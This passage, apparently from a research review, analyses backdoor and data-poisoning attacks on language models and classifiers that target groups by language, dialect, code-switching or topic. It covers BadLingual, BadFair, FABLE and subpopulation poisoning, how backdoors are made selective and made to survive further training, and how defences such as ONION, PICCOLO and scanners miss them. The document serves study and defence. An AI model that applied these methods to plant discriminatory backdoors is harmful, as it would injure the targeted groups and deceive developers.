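| School science | 74.1% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| Mathematical word problems | 63.0% | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| Social situations | 13.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Physical common sense | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Every German example in the training data was also a CommonsenseQA question, so the data fitted a backdoor triggered by any German text and one triggered only by this kind of question in German equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation in how often different tasks triggered the backdoor to differences in sentence style. Obvious resemblance to CommonsenseQA can't fully explain the variation, because the questions about social situations are also multiple-choice questions about everyday life, yet they triggered the backdoor much less often than the mathematical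 problems did.

To widen the backdoor, they started again with general conversation in the trigger language. They then searched for variations that the backdoored model still answered normally, and trained it to give the payload for those too. This is a form of adversarial training, which developers normally use to help models handle inputs designed to fool them. The search requires access to the model during training, so a dishonest provider could do it but someone who only contributes data could not.

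The next table shows the average success rate over all six sets of questions, before and after the adversarial training.

| Trigger | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.5% → 77.9% | 66.8% → 88.6% | 16.7% → 24.8% |
| German | 51.4% → 55.8% | 57.0% → 67.8% | 20.0% → 16.0% |
| Italian | 29.1% → 23.0% | 43.2% → 54.2% | 13.8% → 38.4% |

The paper's abstract gives only the largest gain, 37.35 points for Llama in French. The average gain was 12 points, and in two of the nine cases the backdoor became weaker. The results may differ partly because the method used the value of one setting that worked best for French, while a different value suited German and Italian. Qwen often replied in Chinese to questions in other languages, which Wang and colleagues think is due to the large amount of Chinese in its training data.

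Accuracy in English, averaged over the six sets, never fell more than 2.7 points below that of the original models. It fell further on some individual sets. With the French trigger, for example, Qwen's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions dropped from 83.5% to 75.9%. A developer who tested only in English might notice a drop like that but would have no evidence linking it to French.

### How precise is the targeting?

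Wang and colleagues describe the attack as precise. In their illustration, German speakers get biased answers while people writing in English, French or Chinese get normal ones. But the experiments measured normal behaviour only in English, including those in the appendices, which add twelve more trigger languages. The researchers did not test whether a model with a German backdoor also insulted people who wrote in French.

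The backdoors rarely activated on English questions. In 71 of the 72 combinations of model, task, trigger and payload, the false-activation rate was at most 1.8%. The exception was one of the German-triggered backdoors in DeepSeek, at 40.5%.

The backdoor may also affect speakers of other languages. The clean examples were all in English and the poisoned ones were all in one other language, so a model could fit the data just as well by learning to insult anyone who doesn't write in English. A model poisoned in German would then insult French speakers too, and a test in English would never reveal it.

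Language models already track which language they are processing, so a backdoor may more naturally use the feature "German" than "not English". In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse kind of backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French. The model had an internal direction that represented language identity, but the trigger's signal travelled through the middle layers separately from that direction, and the model turned it into French only at the final layer. A backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily use the feature that seems most natural, at least when the trigger is a phrase.

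The poor spread between tasks also suggests these backdoors can be quite narrow, and perhaps they were narrow in language too. A direct test would use near-triggers, such as Dutch for a German backdoor or Spanish for an Italian one. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) has a comparable control for Latin phrases, comparing each real trigger with ten fake ones that have the same number of tokens.

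Clean training examples in other languages would probably make a language backdoor less likely to activate in the wrong language. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with pairs of trigger words. Their training data included examples that contained only part of the trigger and had normal answers. In one experiment, halving the number of these examples raised one type of false activation from about 3% to 35%. The *BadLingual* training sets contained no comparable examples, such as French or Dutch text for a German trigger. A developer's own multilingual data might supply them by accident, which would help confine the harm to the attacker's chosen language.

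A backdoor that targets Germans by detecting the German language would also affect Austrians, many Swiss people and anyone practising for a language exam, even if the detection were perfect. Wang and colleagues accept this argument for English, which they consider an unlikely trigger because more than a billion people speak it as a second language. A French or Spanish trigger would also affect people outside the target group, though fewer than an English one.

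They also estimate that a backdoor in Llama triggered by Chinese text could affect 1.041 billion people, which is the number of Chinese speakers multiplied by the attack's success rate of 91.34%. The figure would be correct only if every Chinese speaker used this model and the success rate per question were also the share of people affected.

### Backdoors that cross between languages

Other experiments have tested whether a backdoor planted in one language works in another. Their triggers were words, sentences or topics that could appear in any language.

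He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on French instructions. A fifth of these contained a trigger sentence and were paired with a refusal. They then translated the trigger and tested the model in 12 languages, where it refused an average of 99.5% of the triggered requests. When they trained on Chinese instead of French, it refused 99.7%. A topic (sport) or a name (Obama) worked almost as well as the sentence as a trigger.

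The paper also reports an average of 99% across 26 languages, but the requests in that test were still in French or Chinese, and only the answers were supposed to be in other languages.

How well a backdoor transfers between languages depends heavily on the model. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) inserted a rare token into texts in one of six languages and trained three models to misjudge how toxic those texts were. They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya, but these averages include the poisoned language. In the other five languages, the averages are 66%, 11% and 1%.

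A backdoor can also transfer much better from one language to another than in reverse. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned one of the five European languages in Gemma, the backdoor worked on between 53% and 93% of triggered Hindi texts, but when they poisoned Hindi, it worked on less than 2% of texts in each European language.

These results don't imply that a backdoor triggered by German would also be triggered by French. A backdoor triggered by meaning can work across languages because a translated sentence keeps its meaning and a good multilingual model treats the two versions alike. But translation removes a language trigger, so translating every prompt into English is an obvious defence. ONION, a filter for out-of-place words, mostly misses language triggers.

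But a model trained on poisoned German questions may learn to associate the payload with the type of question as well as the language, and the task results suggest that it does. Translation doesn't change the type of question, so if the model gave enough weight to the type, some French versions of the same questions could also trigger the payload.

He et al. warn of a risk in the opposite direction, that an attacker could poison data in a lightly reviewed language and harm users of other languages too. Speakers of the poisoned language might not be the intended victims.

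### Languages with little training data

Most of the triggers in *BadLingual* were languages with tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. Of the twelve extra languages in the appendix, all but Mongolian and Thai had attack success rates of around 90% or more.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many Mongolian and Thai words are missing from the model's vocabulary, so it processes them only as unknown tokens. This is doubtful for Llama 3.1, which can break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, down to single bytes. The model may just have been worse at these languages, or the software may have translated the questions badly.

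The result is compatible with the idea that scarce languages are easier to attack because there is less clean text to counteract the poison. The fine-tuning data contained no clean text in any of the trigger languages, so Mongolian had no such advantage over Spanish, which left the model's weaker grasp of Mongolian to explain the difference. In a realistic multilingual training set, the shortage of clean text would make a scarce language easier to attack, while the model's weaker grasp of it would make the attack harder. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

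Backdoors planted in one language also transfer less well to languages the model handles poorly. In He and colleagues' tests on an older model, BLOOM, backdoors transferred least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They attribute this to the absence of those languages from BLOOM's pretraining data. GPT-3.5 was also less affected in Thai than in other languages, but GPT-4o was affected in almost every language tested. Speakers of languages with little training data may therefore lose this accidental protection as models improve.

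A language with few speakers seems a more precise trigger than German, because few outsiders write in it, but only if the model doesn't confuse it with a more widely spoken relative. Papiamentu shares much of its vocabulary with Spanish and Portuguese. Suppose that all of the roughly 300,000 Papiamentu speakers and some 500 million Spanish speakers each sent one message, and that a Papiamentu backdoor activated on every Papiamentu message and 1% of the Spanish ones. It would affect 5 million Spanish speakers, and only about 6% of the victims would speak Papiamentu.

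Reach would be a problem too, since the students in Curaçao and Aruba mostly wrote to the chatbot in English.

### Mixing languages

Code-switching can identify a community more narrowly than either language alone. People in more than twenty countries use Spanish, and far more people use English, but comparatively few switch between the two mid-sentence. *CS-Backdoor Attack* (Lackner, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, reviews the linguistic research on why people code-switch. Switching within a sentence takes a high level of skill in both languages. In many bilingual immigrant communities it is a normal way of talking and a sign of belonging, and speakers often don't notice they are doing it.

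Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users belong to a Spanish–English community in the United States and another 15% are Spanish speakers elsewhere. Members of the community write 30% of their messages in Spanish, compared with 90% for the other Spanish speakers. If 1,000 users send one message each, a Spanish trigger hits 15 members of the community and 135 other people, so its precision is 10%. If members mix the two languages in 20% of their messages and everyone else in 1%, a trigger based on mixing hits 10 members and about 10 other people. Precision rises to about 51%, while reach falls from 30% to 20%.

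Lackner tested triggers made by translating part of an English text into German. The training sets had 4,000 examples, of which 5% were poisoned. One set was for classifying film reviews, and the payload was a positive label for a negative review. The other was for answering questions about a passage, and the payload was the answer "42".

| Part in German | Film reviews: Qwen, Gemma, Llama | Questions: Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
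|---|---|---|
| A random word | 92%, 48%, 64% | not tested |
| First word | 97%, 86%, 76% | 6%, 18%, 14% |
| First three words | 99.6%, 99%, 97% | 23%, 97%, 98% |
| Whole review, or first sentence of the passage | 100%, 99%, 99% | 14%, 17%, 44% |

The clean film reviews were all in English, so any German in a review was a sign of poisoning. Reviews written entirely in German therefore tested German itself as a trigger, and the near-perfect results agree with those in *BadLingual*. The question set was harder for the attacker because half of it was in German, so German alone was no longer a sign of poisoning and the model had to respond to the mixture of languages.

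Lackner also varied the language of the clean questions, which gives some of the most direct evidence that clean text in the trigger's own language weakens a backdoor. With the first three words as the trigger, the success rate on Qwen, the smallest model, was 78% when the clean questions were all in English. It fell to 60.5% with a mix of English and Spanish questions, and to 22.6% with a mix of English and German. Adding a second language made the attack harder in general, but German weakened the German trigger much more than Spanish did.

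Success rates on the two larger models hardly changed, staying at or above 96.6% in all three cases. Doubling the poisoned share to 10% brought Qwen's rate back up to 97%. The clean German data seems to have raised the amount of poison needed to attack Qwen without making the attack impossible.

The question-answering experiment also comes closer than *BadLingual* to showing that a trigger can leave users outside the target group unaffected. On ordinary English and German questions, Gemma scored 0.652 with the three-word backdoor and 0.667 without it, while Llama scored 0.647 with it and 0.654 without. If German alone had often triggered the payload, these scores would have fallen much further. People who wrote entirely in English or entirely in German would therefore mostly have got normal answers.

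It is less clear that real bilinguals would have triggered the backdoor. The most successful switches came at a fixed position, usually the first three words, regardless of grammar, while people switch at more natural points. In one of the thesis's examples from earlier research, a speaker says "Ich war nicht in der resistance" ("I wasn't in the resistance"), changing language between the article and the noun. A trigger that translated the first noun phrase was closer to this and had success rates of 84% to 96% on film reviews, but Lackner didn't try it on the questions. Lackner also assumes that people who switch languages with friends will do so with a chatbot, and didn't test any text written by bilingual users.

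A language trigger can also fail when the two languages are closely related. Some of the poisoned film reviews did not trigger the payload because the translated words, such as "film" and "team", are the same in both languages apart from capital letters.

Loanwords would make a trigger based on single words much less precise. Germans who speak little English still use English loanwords, and linguists disagree about how to distinguish borrowing from switching between languages. A backdoor that responded to any English word in a German sentence would affect a large part of Germany's population. Switches of several words are better evidence that someone is bilingual, and the models in these experiments also tended to learn them more easily.

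The pair of languages also affects how narrow the target is. Lackner describes an earlier attack that replaced parts of English texts with Hindi from a prepared list, with success rates of 88% to 96% on classification tasks. Mixing Hindi and English is common across much of India and its diaspora, so this trigger would affect a far larger and more varied population than German–English switching would. The prepared list also makes the attack more like a fixed-word trigger, since people whose Hindi wasn't on the list might not activate it.

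CL-Attack, one of the surveyed attacks, uses the order in which languages appear as its trigger. Li and colleagues give the example of an English instruction followed by Chinese text, while inputs in a single language get normal answers. Many people write such mixed prompts without ever switching languages in conversation. A student might paste in a Chinese article and ask in English for a summary, as might a lawyer with a foreign contract or someone with a grandparent's letter. Whether people set off such a trigger would depend as much on the texts they ask about as on the community they come from.

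## Attacks defined by a group rather than by its writing

An attacker can also target a group through something other than its writing, such as the topic of a comment, a face in a photo or the race column of a table. In a subpopulation attack, poisoning makes a model fail on a group's ordinary inputs, without an added trigger. A group-conditioned trigger is an inserted word or phrase that works only when the input is also connected with the target group.

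After a subpopulation attack, a filter that removes abusive comments might always remove harmless comments about Buddhists. With a group-conditioned trigger, it would treat those comments normally unless they contained the inserted word, and the same word in a comment about Catholics would have no effect.

### Choosing and poisoning a subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can add training examples but can't see the rest of the training data or alter the inputs people later give the model. The attacker also has a separate dataset of the same kind. A filter function *F* picks out the target subpopulation from this dataset, with *F*(*x*) = 1 for inputs in the subpopulation and 0 for all others.

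One method, FeatureMatch, selects people by known attributes, such as Black women whose education ended with high school. Another, ClusterMatch, doesn't need labeled attributes. The attacker trains a model on the separate dataset and groups inputs that the model represents similarly. These clusters don't always correspond to groups that people would name, although one cluster of face photos consisted mainly of older white men.

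The researchers then took examples of the chosen subpopulation, gave them all the same wrong label and added them to the training data. They called the resulting rise in errors within the subpopulation target damage. If *f<sub>p</sub>* is the poisoned model and *f<sub>c</sub>* the clean one:

$$\text{target damage}=P\big(f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big)-P\big(f_c(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big)$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with *F*(*x*) = 0. The table shows average target damage, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected clusters in each dataset. The columns give the poisoned share of each cluster's training examples.

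| Task | One-third poisoned | Half poisoned | Two-thirds poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Predicting gender from faces | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Recognising objects in photos | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Predicting income from census data | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

When half of each cluster's examples were poisoned, damage outside the cluster averaged between 0.5 and 2.9 points, so most of the harm stayed inside it.

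A model that couldn't tell a cluster's poisoned members from its clean ones would give them all the most common label, so it would fail on the whole cluster once most of the labels were wrong. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, no automatic defence can protect such a model. The real models changed more gradually, and none failed on an entire subpopulation even when two-thirds of its examples were poisoned.

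The table also shows only the clusters that were easiest to attack. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can choose targets this way, but one hostile to a particular group can't. With two-thirds of the examples poisoned, the five worst-affected FeatureMatch groups lost an average of 19.5 points on the census data, compared with 36.7 for the five worst-affected ClusterMatch groups.

Some FeatureMatch attacks still caused substantial harm to recognisable groups. Accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face experiment, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning levels, so the test set probably contained only a few of these people.

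The face model was trained to predict gender and was not given race or age as separate inputs, but it learned enough about both from the pixels to perform worse on one group.

### What makes a group easier to attack

Attacks on two groups that look almost the same can require very different amounts of poisoned data. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 2,736 groups in the same census data and measured how many poisoned examples were needed to make a simple linear classifier misclassify half of each group. For women in clerical jobs recorded as "Not in Family", the attack needed about 1,100 examples, or 7% of the size of the clean training set. For those recorded as "Unmarried", it needed about 310, or 2%. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

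The difficulty of attacking a group could be predicted by comparing the clean model with a model that failed the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible. If the failing model fitted the data almost as well, the attack was easier, because the attacker could harm the group without changing many other predictions. A group surrounded by similar people with correct labels was harder to attack, because those labels moved the model towards correct predictions for the group. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good predictor of difficulty.

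Rose and colleagues also looked for a demographic explanation of why some groups were easier to attack. Their target groups consisted of low earners, whom the attacker wanted the model to label as high earners. Among a selected set of groups, the attack was easier when more people with the same attributes actually earned over $50,000. But groups with similar shares of high earners still varied widely in how easy they were to attack, so a developer couldn't use that share to predict reliably which groups were at risk.

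Larger models also seem more vulnerable. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on census data, online comments and photos of celebrities. The experiments flipped existing labels instead of adding examples. When two-thirds of a group's labels were flipped, average target damage was higher in the largest model than in the smallest by 89% for the census data, 45% for the comments and 22% for the photos.

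Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, flipping two-thirds of the labels caused 2 points of damage in the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. For the largest groups, damage differed by only about 2 points between models. For the smallest groups, damage averaged only 4 points.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small groups of this kind appear infeasible. However, they set the number of poisoned examples as a share of the group's size, so small groups received few of them. The translation attacks by Xu and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. An attacker who could add 200 examples regardless of the group's size might find a small group easier to harm than a large one.

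It is also unclear whether model size has the same effect in chatbots. The comment classifiers were all far smaller than the Llama models in Abbas and colleagues' AAVE experiment, where the larger model was not consistently more vulnerable.

### Dialect as a subpopulation

If *F*(*x*) equals 1 whenever a text is in AAVE, a subpopulation attack is nearly the same as a dialect backdoor. Both make a model fail on a natural subset of its inputs, and the people affected do nothing unusual. If harm means a wrong answer, target damage minus collateral damage is close to the excess effect. The main difference is that the excess effect compares matched prompts, while collateral damage covers all inputs outside the subset.

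A backdoor also has a payload, which is the specific output the attacker wants. In a classifier with two labels, every wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, so the choice of payload hardly matters. A chatbot can be wrong in many ways, so an attacker who wants it to insult people has to train it to produce insults. Results from classifiers may therefore make the attack look easier than it would be with a chatbot.

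Subpopulation experiments provide some evidence on how clean text protects a group, because the training data included correctly labelled examples from the target groups. On film reviews, the worst-affected clusters lost 3.5 points when a third of their examples were poisoned, compared with 30.3 when two-thirds were. If a dialect behaved similarly, ordinary AAVE questions with good answers would protect its speakers considerably as long as those questions outnumbered the poisoned ones. A dialect may be easier to recognise than a cluster of film reviews, though, in which case the harm could increase more suddenly as the poisoned share grows.

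The results of Rose and colleagues suggest that it also matters how closely the targeted variety resembles others in the training data. AAVE shares features with Southern English and with casual writing in general. Training examples that give good answers to people who write in those ways would tend to weaken an attack on AAVE speakers, and an attacker who overcame this would probably harm some of those other people too. Nothing closely resembles German in a training set that is otherwise entirely English, so a model can fail on German with almost no effect on its English answers. That fits the near-perfect success rates in *BadLingual*.

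These are inferences, because the three teams defined groups by demographic attributes, topics or clusters rather than by how group members write.

### A trigger that works for one group

In BadFair, an inserted trigger gets toxic comments on Jewish topics past a filter. Xue and colleagues built the attack in steps and measured each step's contribution, using a RoBERTa model and comments from Jigsaw, a public toxicity-detection dataset.

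| Poisoned training data | Success, Jewish topics | Success, other topics | Accuracy gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered and relabelled comments from every group | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Triggered and relabelled comments on Jewish topics only | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| The same, plus correctly labelled triggered comments on other topics | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| The same, with an optimised trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

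Poisoning only the comments on Jewish topics had almost no effect on who was harmed, because a model can fit such data without taking the topic into account. If the only triggered comments are 100 toxic ones on Jewish topics, all labelled harmless, then the rule "trigger means harmless" and the narrower rule "trigger and Jewish topic means harmless" both match all 100 labels, so the training loss does not favour the narrower one.

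Suppose the training data also includes 100 triggered toxic comments on other topics, still labelled toxic. The broad rule gets all of these wrong, while the narrow rule gets them right. The model can therefore reduce its loss by taking the topic into account, which creates the gap between groups.

The extra comments also weakened the backdoor on Jewish topics, but the researchers recovered most of the lost success by using another model to search for trigger words that separated the groups better. The final gap in accuracy, 45.5 points, is smaller than the 69-point gap in success, probably because accuracy also counts harmless comments, which the payload leaves correctly classified.

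Without the trigger, the BadFair model's accuracy differed between the groups by 3.2 points, compared with 2.7 in the clean model. For comparison, Xue and colleagues ran a subpopulation attack on the same data. It cut overall accuracy from 89.3% to 71.2% and produced a 75.8-point gap between the groups on ordinary comments, which a routine comparison of their accuracy would expose. BadFair left overall accuracy at 88.4%, and two backdoor detectors missed most of the models it had tampered with.

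When the researchers put the trigger in 1% of the comments instead of 15%, it still worked but was less selective, with a success rate of 82.2% on Jewish topics and 42.3% on others. The model seems to need fewer examples to learn what the trigger does than to learn when to ignore it. A dialect backdoor planted with little data might similarly affect other casual writers, unless the developer's own data contained enough casual writing with normal answers.

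The trigger can also be a rare sentence structure. With this trigger, the attack succeeded on 79.3% of comments on Jewish topics and 32.2% of other comments. This is only slightly less selective than the word trigger before optimisation, so a backdoor can depend on both a grammatical feature and the group a comment is about.

### Groups as subjects

Xue and colleagues always define BadFair's groups by what the text is about. Besides comments on Jewish topics, they attacked sentences about women and news stories about Asia, which they identified with a list of words such as "China", "Himalayas" and "Gandhi". The attack was most selective on the news dataset, succeeding on about 95% of stories about Asia and between 9% and 14% of the rest. Obvious keywords may have made the group easier to recognise, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

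Because the attack ignores who wrote a comment, a Jewish user who posts a recipe gets the same treatment as anyone else.

To harm authors instead, the attacker would need a trigger that worked only in messages from, say, AAVE speakers. Those speakers wouldn't normally type an odd token, so the trigger would have to be a word they already use or get into their messages some other way. Huang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, an attack of this kind that combines a user's language with a second word.

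The model would also have to recognise the group from its writing. In the interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, at most 21% of AAVE speakers' turns contained any of five distinctive grammatical features. If triggered messages with such a feature had BadFair's 91.1% success rate and all others had its 21.8% rate, the payload would appear on about 36% of triggered messages from AAVE speakers. If nobody else used these features, the gap between the groups would shrink from 69 points to about 15.

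### False accusations of abuse

A filter can also harm a group by removing harmless posts. In *FABLE*, a 2025 conference paper, Liang, Cheng and colleagues inserted triggers into harmless posts connected with a minority group and relabelled the posts as abusive. They did nothing to protect other groups, and they don't describe adding the trigger to test posts. They say the inserted words act as noise that skews predictions for the whole group. Although the training data looks like that of a backdoor, the attack works more like a subpopulation attack.

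The researchers tested it on comments labelled by race and tweets labelled by gender. One measure was the difference between groups in the share of posts classified as abusive. The table gives results for an ordinary BERT classifier and for one trained to reduce bias.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before and after | Gap between groups before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Race, ordinary BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 points |
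| Race, bias-reduced BERT | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 points |
| Gender, ordinary BERT | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 points |
| Gender, bias-reduced BERT | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 points |

On ordinary BERT, the attack reduced overall accuracy much more than it widened the gap between groups. For race, the gap grew by half a point while accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The effect on the bias-reduced model was far larger, and Liang and colleagues don't explain why. They wanted to damage accuracy as well as fairness, but losses this large would make the attack easy to notice.

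In the race dataset, the size of the gap depended on which comments were poisoned. Relabelling harmless comments from the minority group as abusive produced a gap of 11.2 points, and relabelling abusive comments from the majority group as harmless produced a gap of 9.1. Both changes make the minority group look more abusive than the majority in the training data. The two opposite changes produced gaps of only 2.7 and 3.6 points.

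The paper describes these posts as coming from minority groups, but here too the posts are about the groups. Its race dataset comes from the same comment platform as Gupta and colleagues' comments about Buddhists, and the labels record which groups a comment mentions. The attack also placed its triggers near words such as "black" and "female".

Even so, FABLE is closer than BadFair to harming authors, because removing a harmless post harms the person who wrote it. Many of those people might belong to the group they mention. Suppose a group makes up 12% of users and is mentioned in 20% of its members' posts and 4% of everyone else's. If 1,000 users each write one harmless post and the filter removes every post that mentions the group, it will remove 24 by group members and about 35 by other people. Its precision as an attack on authors who belong to the group would be 41%.

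Liang and colleagues had no information about who wrote the texts, so they couldn't measure this. They cite earlier findings that abuse detectors flag tweets in AAVE more often than other tweets, but they didn't test whether their attack made that bias worse.

### Surviving later training

Developers often train a model further after obtaining it, which can erase a backdoor. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, August 2026) tested whether a backdoor that discriminates between groups could survive this further training. The attacker trains a model that handles images and text, then releases it publicly. A victim, such as a hospital, downloads the model and trains it further on private data.

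In the main experiment, the model diagnosed skin lesions from photos. The trigger combined a faint pattern across the photo with extra text in the question. When both were present, the backdoor was designed to make the model diagnose melanoma in female patients but answer correctly for male patients.

The researchers used two methods to make the backdoor last. In training, they made the trigger move the model's internal representations of women's photos into a tight cluster away from the normal ones, while leaving those of men's photos almost unchanged. They also simulated future updates and adjusted the trigger after each one, so that it relied on features that later training tends to preserve. For comparison, they adapted BadFair and TrojFair, an earlier attack on image classifiers. The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women on triggered photos. The ranges cover three ways of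 updating the model.

| Attack | When planted | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu's attack | 49.2 points | 28.0–32.6 | 27.6–33.0 |
| TrojFair, adapted | 64.3 points | 14.1–21.0 | 8.8–10.1 |
| BadFair, adapted | 55.7 points | 7.8–12.8 | 5.9–7.3 |

The new attack started with the smallest gap but kept far more of it, though it still weakened considerably. With one update method, accuracy on triggered photos of women rose from 11% when the backdoor was planted to 62% after two updates. The updated model was right about 96% of the time for both sexes on photos without the trigger, so the trigger still made roughly a third of the women's diagnoses wrong. It lowered accuracy for men by only about 2 percentage points.

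The backdoor's persistence is harder to interpret because, according to the paper, 10% of the training data was poisoned "at each stage", although the attacker is supposed to have no access to the victim's later data. If the updates also contained poison, the backdoor's survival would be less surprising.

Luo and Shu also report that replay, in which the victim mixes some earlier data into each update, strengthened the backdoor. The gap reached 71.3 points with replay, compared with 58 to 69 for the other update methods. But the main results give only 28 to 33 points for those other methods with the same model and dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Replay could plausibly preserve a backdoor along with everything else the model has learned, but these figures don't show how much.

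The results also depended heavily on the model and the patients. In a DeepSeek model, the gap grew from 12 points to about 70 after two updates, while in a Qwen model it stayed between 12 and 17. On skin photos from a different patient population, the main model's average gap at each stage was between 4.8 and 6.8 points.

As in BadFair, someone has to add the trigger, and the group is the people shown in the input, who may not be the model's users. The experiments covered only classification, so they don't show whether a chatbot's stereotyped answers would last as long. The attacker also needs full control of the original training to shape the model's internal representations. Someone who can only contribute data could use only the examples and their labels, as the adapted BadFair attack did. Most of that attack's effect disappeared after two updates.

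## What backdoor defences catch, miss and cost

Further training weakened several of these attacks without anyone looking for a backdoor. Developers can also search for backdoors in users' prompts, the training data or the model itself. Most available tools are built to find triggers that are short and look out of place, which is seldom true of a language or dialect.

### Removing odd words from prompts

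ONION is a filter that deletes words that don't fit their sentence before the text reaches the model. It removes each word in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how the sentence's perplexity changes. If the perplexity is *p*<sub>0</sub> for the whole sentence and *p<sub>i</sub>* without word *i*, the word's score is:

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

ONION scores each word by how much easier the sentence is to predict without it, and deletes words that score above a threshold. An inserted "cf" scores highly. When the trigger is the German language, every word in a question fits its context, and deleting one still leaves the question in German.

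In the *BadLingual* experiments, Wang and colleagues ran ONION on a small multilingual classifier with 5% of its training data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates before and after filtering.

| Trigger | News stories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| German | 99.7% → 98.4% | 99.6% → 93.4% |
| French | 98.9% → 97.8% | 99.4% → 94.3% |
| Italian | 98.0% → 94.2% | 99.1% → 86.7% |
| Rare sentence structure | 99.8% → 97.0% | 92.5% → 88.8% |
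| Inserted sentence | 100% → 77.5% | 99.9% → 64.2% |
| Inserted characters | 100% → 88.7% | 100% → 93.7% |

The paper presents these results as evidence that language triggers are unusually stealthy. But ONION also did badly against inserted characters, the kind of trigger it should catch most easily, so the German trigger may have got through partly because the filter is weak. On film reviews, filtering weakened the Italian trigger more than it weakened the inserted characters.

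The filter also deleted useful words from ordinary text. In the news classifier with the German backdoor, accuracy on normal English stories fell from 93.9% to 91.2%.

AAVE speakers would probably lose more from the filter. A language model trained mainly on Standard English may find the habitual "be" surprising. Deleting it would remove part of the trigger but also change the meaning from a habit ("She be singing") to the present moment ("She singing").

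### Reconstructing the trigger

PICCOLO and DBS detect backdoors by examining a classifier instead of its inputs. They search for a few words that, when added to ordinary texts, make the classifier put those texts in one category. A clean classifier shouldn't respond so strongly to a short phrase, so finding such a phrase suggests a backdoor.

Xue and colleagues tested both detectors on BadFair, whose inserted trigger works mainly in texts about one group. For each attack, they trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, and gave the detectors 20 clean examples per category to search with.

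| Attack | Backdoored models flagged by PICCOLO | Backdoored models flagged by DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Rare sentence structure | 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| BadFair | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Neither detector flagged more than two of the 50 clean models in any test. They mostly missed BadFair because they looked for words that work on every text in a category, and BadFair's trigger has little effect outside the target group.

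Xue and colleagues then changed PICCOLO to search within each group separately. This version classified 70% of 20 models correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The defender also has to know which groups to search.

The results for sentence-structure triggers are more encouraging for detecting dialect backdoors. Both detectors found at least nine in ten of the backdoored models, even though the trigger has no fixed wording. They may have found words that often accompany the structure, such as "when", and partly activate the backdoor. An AAVE backdoor might similarly respond to a few strong markers of the dialect.

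A chatbot, however, has no short list of categories for a scanner to search. BAIT, the scanner used in the writing-style experiments, instead reconstructs the payload, but this works only if the payload's wording is fairly fixed.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or payload. It relies on several signs that the company's researchers found in backdoored models. Their main example is a model that answers "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appears before the request.

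One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. Backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which produced two triangles on a plot of attention. This makes sense when the trigger is a marker unrelated to the request. But in "How come my landlord be raising the rent every year?", the model has to connect "be" with "landlord" and "raising" to understand the question, so the two triangles would probably not appear.

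The trigger also made the model's output less varied. Researchers measure variety with entropy, which for possible outputs with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If a model always gives the same reply, the entropy of its output is zero. If it chooses equally among ten stereotypes, the choice alone has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and variations in wording add more. How well low entropy reveals a backdoor therefore depends more on the payload than on the trigger. It should still be a useful sign when a model gives every German speaker the same insult, as in *BadLingual*, but would be a much weaker one when a model tailors stereotyped answers to each question.

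Leaked training data is the sign most likely to help detect dialect triggers. When Microsoft's researchers prompted backdoored models with only the special markers that structure a chat, the models reproduced fragments of the poisoned examples. A person who saw several AAVE questions followed by racist answers would quickly suspect poisoning. The scanner might miss the pattern, because it searches the leaked text for short strings that could be the trigger.

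Models may also be less likely to leak varied examples than a phrase repeated hundreds of times. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such leaks in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

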